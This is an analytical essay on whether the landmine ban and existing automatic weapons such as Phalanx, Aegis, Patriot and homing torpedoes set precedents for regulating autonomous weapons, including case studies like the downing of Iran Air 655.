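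An objection to targeting people fits the treaty's definition best, because the treaty covers mines designed to be set off by a person but not those designed to be set off by a vehicle. But this can't be the whole objection either, because the negotiators did not ban rifles or command-detonated charges, which are also meant for people. They also allowed anti-handling devices, which kill people without anyone deciding to fire.

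The treaty bans mines for which a person is both the target and the trigger, mostly because of the harm to civilians and how long that harm lasted. The ban covers more than those reasons require, probably because a broad rule is easier to enforce. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether an army has any anti-personnel mines than whether only one in a thousand would still work after 120 days. A government allowed to keep mines that meet that standard could also lay them badly.

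None of this shows that the signatories thought it wrong in itself for a device to kill a person without a human decision. Someone who holds that principle can point out that the treaty is consistent with it for most mines, but has to argue for the principle separately. The treaty is a bigger problem for the argument from precedent, because most states have now rejected the example it needs, weapons that a person sets off by walking past. Anyone making it would have to rely on weapons that strike vehicles, ships or missiles, and then explain why people may be treated the same way.

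### Results since 1999

The treaty took effect in 1999. The campaign's annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, tracks how well the treaty is working. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest edition, lists 162 parties, of which 94 have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Thirty-two parties have cleared all the anti-personnel mines known to be on their territory, including Croatia, which declared that it had finished in March 2026. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in breach of the treaty.

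Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Of these, 1,955 died and 4,930 survived with injuries, and it is not known whether the other 44 survived, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and half of the civilians of known age were children.

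Human Rights Watch links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That explains much of the harm in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines and casualties reached 1,891. It explains less in Syria, where civilians returning after the fall of the Assad government are being hurt by mines that soldiers laid years ago. Casualties there rose by more than half, to 1,602, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes a member of the *Landmine Monitor* team calling this "a post-war crisis".

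Myanmar and Syria, which don't belong to the treaty, together account for about half of all recorded casualties. This is consistent with the ban having worked where governments accepted it, but doesn't prove it, since countries at peace find it easier to accept a ban. Joining also doesn't clear mines already in the ground. Of the 54 countries and areas with casualties in 2025, 39 were parties, and Afghanistan had the most casualties among them, with almost 500. The 2025 total is hard to compare with the 10,000 or more a year that campaigners reported in the 1990s, because the older number was an estimate and the newer one is a count of known cases, which surely misses some.

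### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

No state had left the treaty until 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between June and August that year. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December. Finland's followed early in 2026, and Poland's was last, on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

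All five governments blamed Russia, which never joined the treaty and has the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief for the Tallinn defence think tank ICDS, Théa Delval and Luca Rogers make the military case for mines, which slow attackers and channel them into places where artillery and drones can hit them. Before Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, Russian forces built a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields and several layers of trenches, and it did much to stop the Ukrainian advance. The Baltic states are building their own defensive belt. They intend to lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting starts, and they hope that being open about the plan will help deter Russia.

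Article 20 explains the timing of the withdrawals. A state can normally leave six months after notifying the United Nations and giving its reasons, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. A government that waits for an invasion before giving notice is therefore too late to leave during the war. Delval and Rogers conclude that the five states left while they still lawfully could.

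Critics answer that the governments never showed they needed these mines. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób*, says nobody produced data during Poland's withdrawal showing that anti-personnel mines had held back Russian troops in Ukraine. According to the article, military experts credit a series of barriers. The evidence from 2023 has the same weakness, because Delval and Rogers discuss the tactical value of landmines in general, including anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Treaty has always allowed. A defender may well want anti-personnel mines to stop soldiers on foot from clearing the anti-vehicle ones, but the evidence from the Russian line doesn't show how much the anti-personnel mines added.

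Critics also point to the danger to people who will live near the minefields afterwards, since modern mines can destroy themselves but some will fail to. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was "gravely alarmed" by the withdrawals. Abramson reports that the remaining parties expressed only regret at their annual meeting in December 2025, and that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The states that left are still bound by the general rules of war, including distinction, and have promised to respect them.

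The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the conflict. The treaty has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine has to rely on the general law of treaties. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty. This resembles the doctrine in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can sometimes release a state from its obligations if a fundamental change of circumstances has radically transformed what a treaty requires of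 it.

Ukraine's argument for suspending the treaty faces two difficulties. First, states agreed never to use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, and armies use them in wars, so war can hardly count as an unforeseen circumstance. Second, Article 20 restricts withdrawal by a party at war, which remains bound by the treaty. If such a party could suspend its obligations instead, that restriction would have almost no effect. Delval and Rogers find Ukraine's position hard to sustain, and the parties formally declared in December 2025 that the treaty does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor (2025) had already called the attempt unlawful. Ukraine has since produced and used new anti-personnel mines, some 3D-printed and some dropped by drones.

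Ukraine's moral case is stronger than its legal one. Russia, the invader, is not bound by the ban and has mined Ukrainian land on a huge scale, so it seems harsh to hold only the victim to the rule. But many of the people Ukrainian mines may later injure will be Ukrainian civilians, and Russia's conduct does not reduce that danger.

American policy has loosened too. President Biden's 2022 policy restricted the use of anti-personnel mines, although his administration made an exception in late 2024 to send some to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo that rescinded the 2022 policy and ordered a new one that removes geographic limits and lets combatant commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which expire. Abramson notes that the treaty would still ban these. The American approach resembles the 1996 protocol in focusing mainly on how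 long mines remain active, whereas the treaty's parties decided that a timer was not enough.

American forces may have scattered air-dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to the *Landmine Monitor*, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The claim rests on visual evidence that open-source researchers reviewed and geolocated. Even if the claim is right, a party to the Ottawa Treaty could have done the same without breaking the ban, because the treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines. The general law of war would determine whether the strikes were indiscriminate.

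The governments that left argued that they now needed anti-personnel mines. They did not claim that the mines had become better at sparing civilians, or that the signatories of 1997 had misunderstood the harm. Their argument fits a weapon whose harm can be weighed against its usefulness, but hardly one that is wrong in itself. Many of the remaining parties still describe the mines as indiscriminate and reject any military advantage as a justification, so states that once signed the same absolute ban no longer agree on what kind of wrong it was meant to prevent.

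### Whether the mine campaign is a model for autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations launched in 2013, borrowed much of its approach from the mine campaign, and some of its members had worked on both. Rosert and Sauer argue that this was a mistake. They compared the campaign with the successful campaigns against anti-personnel mines and blinding laser weapons, and concluded that the methods of persuasion transfer well enough but the central argument and the proposed treaty do not.

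Rosert and Sauer point out that anyone can recognise a mine, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. The mine campaign also had a simple message, a characteristic injury and thousands of victims to photograph. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had nothing comparable in 2020. They argued that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, but better technology might one day make that untrue. Rosert and Sauer would argue instead that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity by treating people as objects. They would also replace the demand for a ban with a positive duty to keep weapons under human control.

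The point about recognition is only partly convincing. Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine by how it goes off, which is a function too, rather than by its shape or explosive, and the dispute over Spider arose because one device could have two modes. The negotiators wrote a usable rule by making the design decisive, but checking compliance would be much harder with software. An inspector who opens a munition can see whether a tripwire is connected to the detonator, but a military could update a thousand drones overnight and leave no outward sign. That difference is large enough to support Rosert and Sauer's conclusion, even if autonomy isn't the first weapon function that states have tried to ban.

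Their warning about discrimination is sound advice to campaigners, but it needs qualifying as an account of the mine ban. The campaign relied on the argument that mines are indiscriminate, but the treaty's definition does not. A mine that learned to recognise soldiers would still be illegal for the parties. A treaty banning autonomous weapons from targeting people could be written the same way, and it would still apply when recognition software improved. States would still need a reason to sign it, and dignity might provide one. The mine ban offers little evidence on whether it would, since the ban's supporters talked mainly about amputations, farmland and children.

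The lack of victims may matter less than Rosert and Sauer suggest. Governments banned blinding lasers, one of their own comparisons, in 1995, before armies regularly used them. But most people can imagine going blind. It is less obvious what injury they should imagine from an autonomous weapon, since its bullet or explosion may be no different from any other.

They also doubted that campaigners should copy the move to Ottawa. A mine ban already had wide support when the negotiations left the United Nations, whereas only 30 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020. They preferred to stay in the UN forum and press it to vote by majority. The recent withdrawals partly support their caution, because the five states left over a threat from a neighbour that had never joined. But a majority vote could not have bound Russia either, since a state that loses the vote can refuse to ratify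 the result. Requiring consensus would have kept the major powers involved, but it had produced a weak compromise in 1996.

Their proposed duty of human control is closer to the Ottawa Treaty than they seem to recognise. The treaty doesn't ban command-detonated charges, so it already treats a human decision as enough to exempt an explosive charge. It could leave that decision undefined without much risk, since a soldier watching a path usually sees who is coming. But an officer supervising hundreds of drones through a screen might approve each strike while knowing no more about the target than Spider's operator does in the dark.

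## Phalanx and Aegis: ship defences that can fire on their own

Most states have given up anti-personnel mines, so people who argue from precedent need an accepted weapon that strikes objects rather than people. The usual example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that can shoot down an incoming missile without a human order. The US Navy has had it since about 1980, and many other navies have bought it. Aegis, the combat system that runs the radar and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, can also fire on its own if the crew sets it to. Campaigners have mostly not opposed either system, although both have killed people by mistake.

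### One engagement

Phalanx is a ship's last layer of defence. According to the US Navy, it defends against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other weapons. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* says that the whole system, from the search radar to the gun, sits on a single mount and needs very little deck space or wiring. It can also work without help from anything else on the ship.

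A cruise missile might approach a ship just above the waves at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound. Phalanx's search radar sweeps the horizon and filters out echoes from stationary objects. When it detects a moving object, the computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its course could take it into the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. These checks make up the gun's target profile, and they concern only how the object moves. Phalanx does not read identification signals from friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet flying straight at the ship could match the profile just as well as an enemy missile.

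If the object passes the checks, the mount swings towards it and a second radar tracks it precisely. The gun is effective out to about 1.5 kilometres, a distance the missile covers in five seconds. A round takes roughly two seconds to fly that far, so the computer must aim several hundred metres ahead of the missile. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) gives the rate of fire as 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute and the magazine as 1,550 rounds. At the faster rate, the gun would empty the magazine in about 21 seconds.

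Because the first rounds may miss, the radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the missile, which FAS calls closed-loop fire control. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it while the burst continues. In the last step, kill assessment, the system uses the radar data to check whether the missile is still coming. The gun keeps firing until it is not, then stops, and the search begins again.

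A person is too slow for this. If the radar picks up the missile five kilometres away, the crew has less than 12 seconds before it comes within range of the gun and less than 17 before it hits. An alert sailor facing a single missile might notice the mark on the screen, judge what it is and press a button in that time. Nobody could do it for several missiles at once, or for one flying at twice the speed of sound, and no human gunner could correct the aim several times a second. The crew can override the gun, but once it starts firing, a supervisor has time to do little more than notice that it is firing.

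Not using the automatic mode also carries a risk. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

### What Phalanx has hit by mistake

In October 1989, USS *El Paso* used its Phalanx to shoot down a target drone in an exercise. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. USS *Iwo Jima* was in the line of fire, and rounds struck its bridge, killing an officer and wounding a sailor. The falling drone presumably still moved enough like a target to pass the computer's checks.

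During the Gulf War in February 1991, Iraq fired a missile towards the battleship USS *Missouri*. The *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. The frigate USS *Jarrett* was a few kilometres away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody died.

The third accident happened in June 1996, when the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was practising against a target towed on a long cable by an American A-6 aircraft. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators blamed the gunnery officer for giving the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range.

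In each case, the gun worked much as its designers intended, and the incident happened mainly because of how people had used it. Someone who knows that Phalanx responds only to movement can foresee that it might fire at chaff, or at the aircraft in front of a towed target. The gun is predictable in the same way as a simple mine, so it is fair to hold its crew responsible for what it does. One death in several decades is a good record for a weapon that hundreds of ships have carried, but the gun has hardly ever fired at anything except practice targets, so the record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

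Phalanx had its best-known combat success in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing missiles at shipping for months, and American destroyers had been using their own missiles to shoot these down many kilometres away. That night, one cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. At the speed in the example above, the missile was about five seconds from hitting the ship.

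### How a crew sets Aegis in advance

Aegis works on a much larger scale than Phalanx. Its radar can track many aircraft and ships at once over long distances, and its computers combine the radar data with reports from other vessels. The results are displayed in a darkened room where the captain and about two dozen others work. Its missiles can hit an aircraft long before anyone on the ship could see it.

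The crew sets rules in advance, which the navy calls doctrine, for how the computers treat different contacts. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had several in force in July 1988. Under one rule, the system sent an identification query every minute to contacts more than five nautical miles away. Another sounded an alert when an approaching aircraft was between 45 and 55 miles away. A third labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was more than 30 miles away and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, far faster than a typical airliner.

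A crew can write a rule for firing based on speed, height, direction, distance and identification signals. The rule might cover only fast, low-flying objects that approach from one side of the ship and send no friendly signal. Such a rule is a target profile, and the captain has to judge it in advance, as an engineer does with a mine. But the captain's profile can be far more detailed than the engineer's, and the captain can cancel it at any moment.

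The mode determines what happens when a contact matches the profile. In manual mode, the crew selects the target and takes it through each step. In semi-automatic mode, the computers do most of the preparation, such as calculating an intercept and assigning a launcher, but a person must order the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at any contact that matches the profile unless someone stops it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the person's role in such a mode as sometimes only a time-limited veto.

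### Iran Air 655

In the worst accident involving Aegis, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, almost second by second.

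The airliner took off at 10.17 local time, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Aegis detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. The tapes show that the aircraft then climbed steadily, stayed within its 20-mile-wide air corridor and sent the identification code that the control tower had assigned. It was at 13,500 feet and still climbing when the missiles hit.

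The crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, a belief that began with a mistake about an identification signal. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer radio queries with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in what the navy calls Mode III, while Mode II is for military use. The Americans knew that Iranian F-14s had used a particular Mode II code, and the sailor in charge of identification saw that code on his display and reported an F-14.

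Fogarty's team concluded that the Mode II code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airfield. The marker followed the aircraft, but the device that picked up transponder replies stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds because an operator had to move it by hand. Unusual air conditions that day carried radio signals much farther than normal, so the device could have picked up a reply from the military aircraft that the sailor attributed to the airliner. The main Aegis computers never linked a Mode II code to the flight.

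The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. His console would have shown it climbing, but three other sailors also said it was descending. Fogarty considered whether the petty officer had misread the screen or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit.

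Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so Rogers relied on what his officers told him. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away.

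The ship had been sending radio warnings on a military and an international distress frequency. Navy briefings had told crews that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the international one, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the warnings were for.

Rogers turned the firing key at 10.24. The system did not fire on its own, and the crew had trouble getting it to fire at all. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request radar guidance for the missiles, because an inexperienced officer had not completed the steps to authorise it.

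Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. These conclusions are accurate, but they somewhat understate how badly the system was designed for a crew in combat. The computers had the correct altitude, but the captain's main display did not show it, and operators could easily leave the identification equipment pointed at the wrong place. Fogarty recommended looking at ways to fix both problems.

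The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the mistakes changed the outcome. Crowe thought it unlikely that the false altitude reports had decided it, because an attacker can fly at any altitude and send any code. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Some evidence for Crist's view comes from the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, whose captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he wasn't in a battle, but it shows that a person with accurate information could judge the aircraft correctly.

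The crew's orders had made things worse. A standing rule classed every aircraft that took off from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and the guidance warned that a suicide attacker might seem to be operating normally right up to the attack. An airliner's pilots could do little to show they were not a threat except answer the radio or turn away. Like Phalanx, the crew ended up responding mainly to movement, in this case the aircraft's continued approach.

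The investigation found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the navy. Fogarty wrote that Iran must share responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. The inquiry recorded that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters during the fight. Crist was more critical of Rogers's adviser on air threats, who could have seen the airliner's true altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. According to papers the US Department of Defense released, the defence secretary ordered the only administrative censure in the case withdrawn. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

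There was no responsibility gap here, even though nobody was punished. The people involved could have checked the altitude, and their superiors could have written better orders and bought better displays. The government decided that their mistakes were excusable, and one can disagree with that decision without thinking that the machine's role meant nobody was to blame.

### When the machine was wrong

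The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had nearly the opposite cause. Patriot is a land-based American missile system that protects troops and bases from aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired because they believed they were under attack.

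A British inquiry found several causes. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery had no proper link to the wider network, where someone might have recognised the Tornado. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly is often called automation bias.

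Crews had good reason to trust the software. Ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that a crew that checks each one may act too late. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the US Army, wrote that these engagements are "too complex and time-limited" for a person to take part in each one directly (quoted in Bode and Watts). But a crew that has learned to trust the system against missiles will probably also trust it when it mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

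The crew of the *Vincennes* misread the situation even though their computers had the right data. In Kuwait and Iraq, the computers were wrong and the crews went along with them. Training crews to rely more on the machine might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Neither case supports a simple rule that a human must decide. Rogers personally turned the key, and Flight 655 was still shot down. The crews needed a quick and reliable way to notice when their own beliefs disagreed with the machine's data, or when the machine's label did not fit what they could find out for themselves.

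Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

### Why few people objected

Despite these accidents, even opponents of autonomous weapons have usually accepted ship defences. In a 2020 paper that Bode and Watts quote, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", the standard the campaign wants in a treaty. It reasoned that these systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them. US policy likewise exempts supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for many other autonomous weapons.

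The strongest reason is the choice of target. A cruise missile has nobody on board, so hitting one harms no one directly, and an attacking missile has no civilian status that might protect it. When the gun fires at a missile, much of the judgement that the law of war demands is therefore unnecessary. But Phalanx has more kinds of target than its defenders usually mention. General Dynamics also lists aircraft, helicopters and small fast boats, all of which may have people on board. The US Navy added a camera system so that Phalanx could deal with boats. According to early descriptions, that version kept a person in the loop for those targets, which makes moral sense because a fast boat might be carrying fishermen.

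Self-defence also helps to justify these weapons, but only partly. A ship under missile attack has an urgent reason to shoot, and whoever launched the missile created the danger. But armies also lay minefields to protect themselves, and anti-personnel mines were still subject to a ban. A defensive purpose justifies shooting down a real attacker, but it doesn't ensure that the weapon fires only at attackers.

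Phalanx has an advantage over a mine because a crew supervises it. They can switch it on when an attack seems likely and off when a friendly helicopter is due to land. Choosing when the gun is active is much more useful than being able to interrupt it in the last five seconds. The *Vincennes* inquiry found that her one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so the crew had the gun ready but were keeping it from firing.

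The open sea makes mistakes less likely, since a captain can often assume that nothing harmless will approach at several hundred metres a second just above the water. That assumption depends on where the ship is. In 1988, commercial air routes covered at least half of the navigable waters of the Persian Gulf, and more than 1,000 airline flights crossed it each week. According to Fogarty's report, the navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean. Armies now also use Phalanx on land to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. The land version fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air, because those that miss would otherwise fall on people living nearby.

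The case for accepting Phalanx is therefore good when the gun is switched on briefly and almost anything nearby that matches its target profile will be a missile. The case weakens as the range of targets widens and other traffic increases. The precedent would support AI weapons only if they had a similarly reliable target profile in the places where armies would use them.

### Whether practice has lowered the standard

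Bode and Watts object to treating air defences as a safe precedent. They catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and studied four cases of failure in detail: Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They conclude that human control over these weapons has often become "meaningless" in two senses: the systems are too fast and complex for operators to really deliberate, and the operators' role has shrunk as designers handed one task after another to machines.

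In their account, the operator has gone from actively controlling the weapon to passively watching it, and the remaining job is small but impossibly difficult. After hours of routine, the operator must work out in a few seconds whether the computer has made a mistake. If the operator fails, investigators can call it human error, although hardly anyone could have succeeded.

Armed forces bought these systems, used them and treated the operator's reduced role as normal. Bode and Watts's larger claim is that this practice has set a low norm, or shared idea of what is appropriate, for human control without any public debate. No government announced that a brief veto counts as enough. Diplomats at the UN have spent years discussing how much human control a treaty should require. If they treat existing air defences as obviously acceptable, they may adopt that low standard without noticing.

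In 2014 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that Phalanx was an exception to the rule that people acquire the targets, but that even then "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This could mean that a sailor approved each target, which would be reassuring, or only that a sailor had switched the gun to automatic, which is much less control than most listeners would have assumed. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts later urged Parliament to have Britain acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used, and to learn from them.

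The evidence for the historical part of the argument is weaker. Bode and Watts had to rely heavily on press releases, sales material and media reports, and they warn that their entries are indicative rather than definite. Their case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often crews supervise these systems successfully. It is also hard to prove that a standard has fallen without knowing what it was before. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* complains that people interpret "meaningful human control" in widely varying ways. Some of the control that Bode and Watts say has been lost may never have existed. Before automatic guns, crews facing fast missiles did not calmly consider each target, and their ships were often hit.

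Iran Air 655 only partly fits Bode and Watts's argument. The crew had to make sense of a complex system under great pressure, as they would predict. But people identified the target and chose to fire, and the computers had the correct data. A later captain with less influence over the decision might have done better.

The best reply is that human control matters, but not every weapon needs the same amount. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue this in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants limits on robotic weapons. They suggest that milder forms of control may be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles, and for weapons that work in very restricted surroundings, but not for a weapon that looks for targets in an area full of civilians. On this view, accepting Phalanx sets no precedent for other weapons, because Phalanx is acceptable only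 under conditions that most of them do not meet.

One can also reply that human control starts earlier. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* argues that designers and campaign planners also exercise control, long before anyone fires. With Phalanx, the important decisions are what speed limits to set in the profile, what rules to set for switching the gun on, and where to position nearby ships. A captain can spend several hours making those decisions carefully, which a sailor with five seconds can't do.

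Bode and Watts think the decisive element is what the operator can do when the weapon is used, so earlier control isn't enough. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choices. The Patriot case supports them on this point, since its designers' broad criteria were a form of earlier control, and the crew in Kuwait had no good way to correct those criteria.

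However, their third condition would rule out Phalanx in automatic mode if applied strictly to each engagement, because nobody can question the gun's choice of target in the time a missile takes to cross the last 1.5 kilometres. Few people would tell a crew in the *Gravely*'s position to leave the gun off for that reason. A workable rule would have to accept careful limits on target, place and time instead of a decision about each shot, and also cover what happens when those limits no longer hold. Patriot's crews, for example, were using procedures meant for ballistic missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

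## Fire-and-forget missiles and homing torpedoes

A ship's crew can switch Phalanx off when a friendly aircraft approaches, but most crews cannot stop or redirect a homing missile or torpedo after launching it. A fire-and-forget missile finds and hits its target with no further guidance from the operator. These weapons are closer than ship defences to the AI weapons now in dispute, because they go out and attack ships and vehicles with people on board. Armed forces have used them since 1943 with little objection, although they have sometimes hit ships that nobody had aimed at.

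### The torpedoes of 1943

The Mark 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, was the first weapon of this kind that the United States mass-produced, and it went into combat in May 1943. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, counts it as the start of eight decades of American experience with autonomous functions in weapons.

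An aircraft dropped Fido where a German submarine had just dived. The torpedo went to a set depth and circled, picking up sound through hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle. When it detected propeller noise above a certain level, it steered towards the side where the noise was louder. The airman had chosen a submarine he had seen minutes earlier, but the torpedo followed only sound, and a British submarine or a freighter could have sounded similar. The designers did not try to make it distinguish between them. If it rose to within about 12 metres of the surface, it returned to circling, which protected surface ships without the torpedo having to recognise them.

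Germany brought its own acoustic torpedoes into service that year, mainly to sink the warships escorting Allied convoys. The escorts began towing noisemakers to draw the torpedoes away. German submarine crews had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing, in case the torpedo homed in on their own propellers. Both sides could take these precautions because they knew what the torpedo would respond to.

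### From launch to impact

Hitting the target is harder for a radar-guided anti-ship missile such as the American Harpoon, which may start 100 kilometres away. At about 1,100 kilometres an hour, it takes around five and a half minutes to cover that distance. In that time a frigate moving at 30 knots can travel five kilometres in any direction.

The launching crew chooses a ship but gives the missile a position. The missile flies there low over the water, using its own motion sensors to track its location. Its radar seeker stays off for most of the flight so that it does not reveal the missile or lock on to another ship along the way. At a set distance from the expected position, the radar switches on and sweeps the sea ahead. If it finds a strong enough echo inside its search window, it locks on. If it finds several, a built-in rule selects one, perhaps the first or the largest. From then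 on, the seeker ignores echoes that are not close to the one it picked.

Most homing missiles then steer by a method called proportional navigation. The seeker measures how fast the direction to the target is changing, and the missile turns the same way at several times that rate. If the direction changes by half a degree a second and the multiplier is four, the missile turns by two degrees a second. When the direction stops changing while the distance keeps shrinking, the missile and target are on a collision course. The calculation is the same whether the target is a frigate or a civilian ferry.

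Once the seeker switches on, the missile selects the target instead of the crew. It will hit the ship the crew chose only if the crew was right about what would be in the search window. If a Harpoon crew has a good estimate of the target's distance as well as its direction, it can have the seeker switch on late and search a small patch of sea, which makes hitting the chosen ship more likely. If the crew knows only the direction, the seeker has to switch on early and search a much larger area, and the missile may attack the first ship the seeker finds.

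### Three misdirected strikes

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets launched two Exocets, French missiles with radar seekers, at a group of British ships. The pilots were aiming at marks on a radar screen and probably hoped one was an aircraft carrier. The carrier HMS *Hermes* was there, and *The Conveyor's Last Voyage* places two other ships close by: the frigate HMS *Ambuscade* and the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship the British government had taken over to carry helicopters and supplies.

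*Ambuscade* fired chaff to confuse the missiles' radar. The web history *Atlantic Conveyor* reconstructs what happened next. The Exocets seem to have headed for the chaff, passed behind the frigate, rejected the decoy and searched again. *Hermes* was ahead of them, but bow-on and just emerging from her own chaff. The *Conveyor* was turning onto her ordered course, which left her almost side-on, so she would have given the larger radar echo. Both missiles hit her. Twelve men died, and the British lost most of the heavy-lift helicopters intended for the land campaign.

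This account relies on inference, because the missiles left no record of what their seekers had detected. If it is right, a decoy that saved one ship sent the missiles on to another. The history treats the loss as a British mistake and describes the ship as accidentally sent to her destruction. The Royal Navy held a board of inquiry, whose file is listed in The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*. Hitting the *Conveyor* instead of *Hermes* did not in itself put Argentina in the wrong, since a ship carrying military helicopters to a war is a lawful target, but the missiles would have homed in on a neutral cargo ship in the same way.

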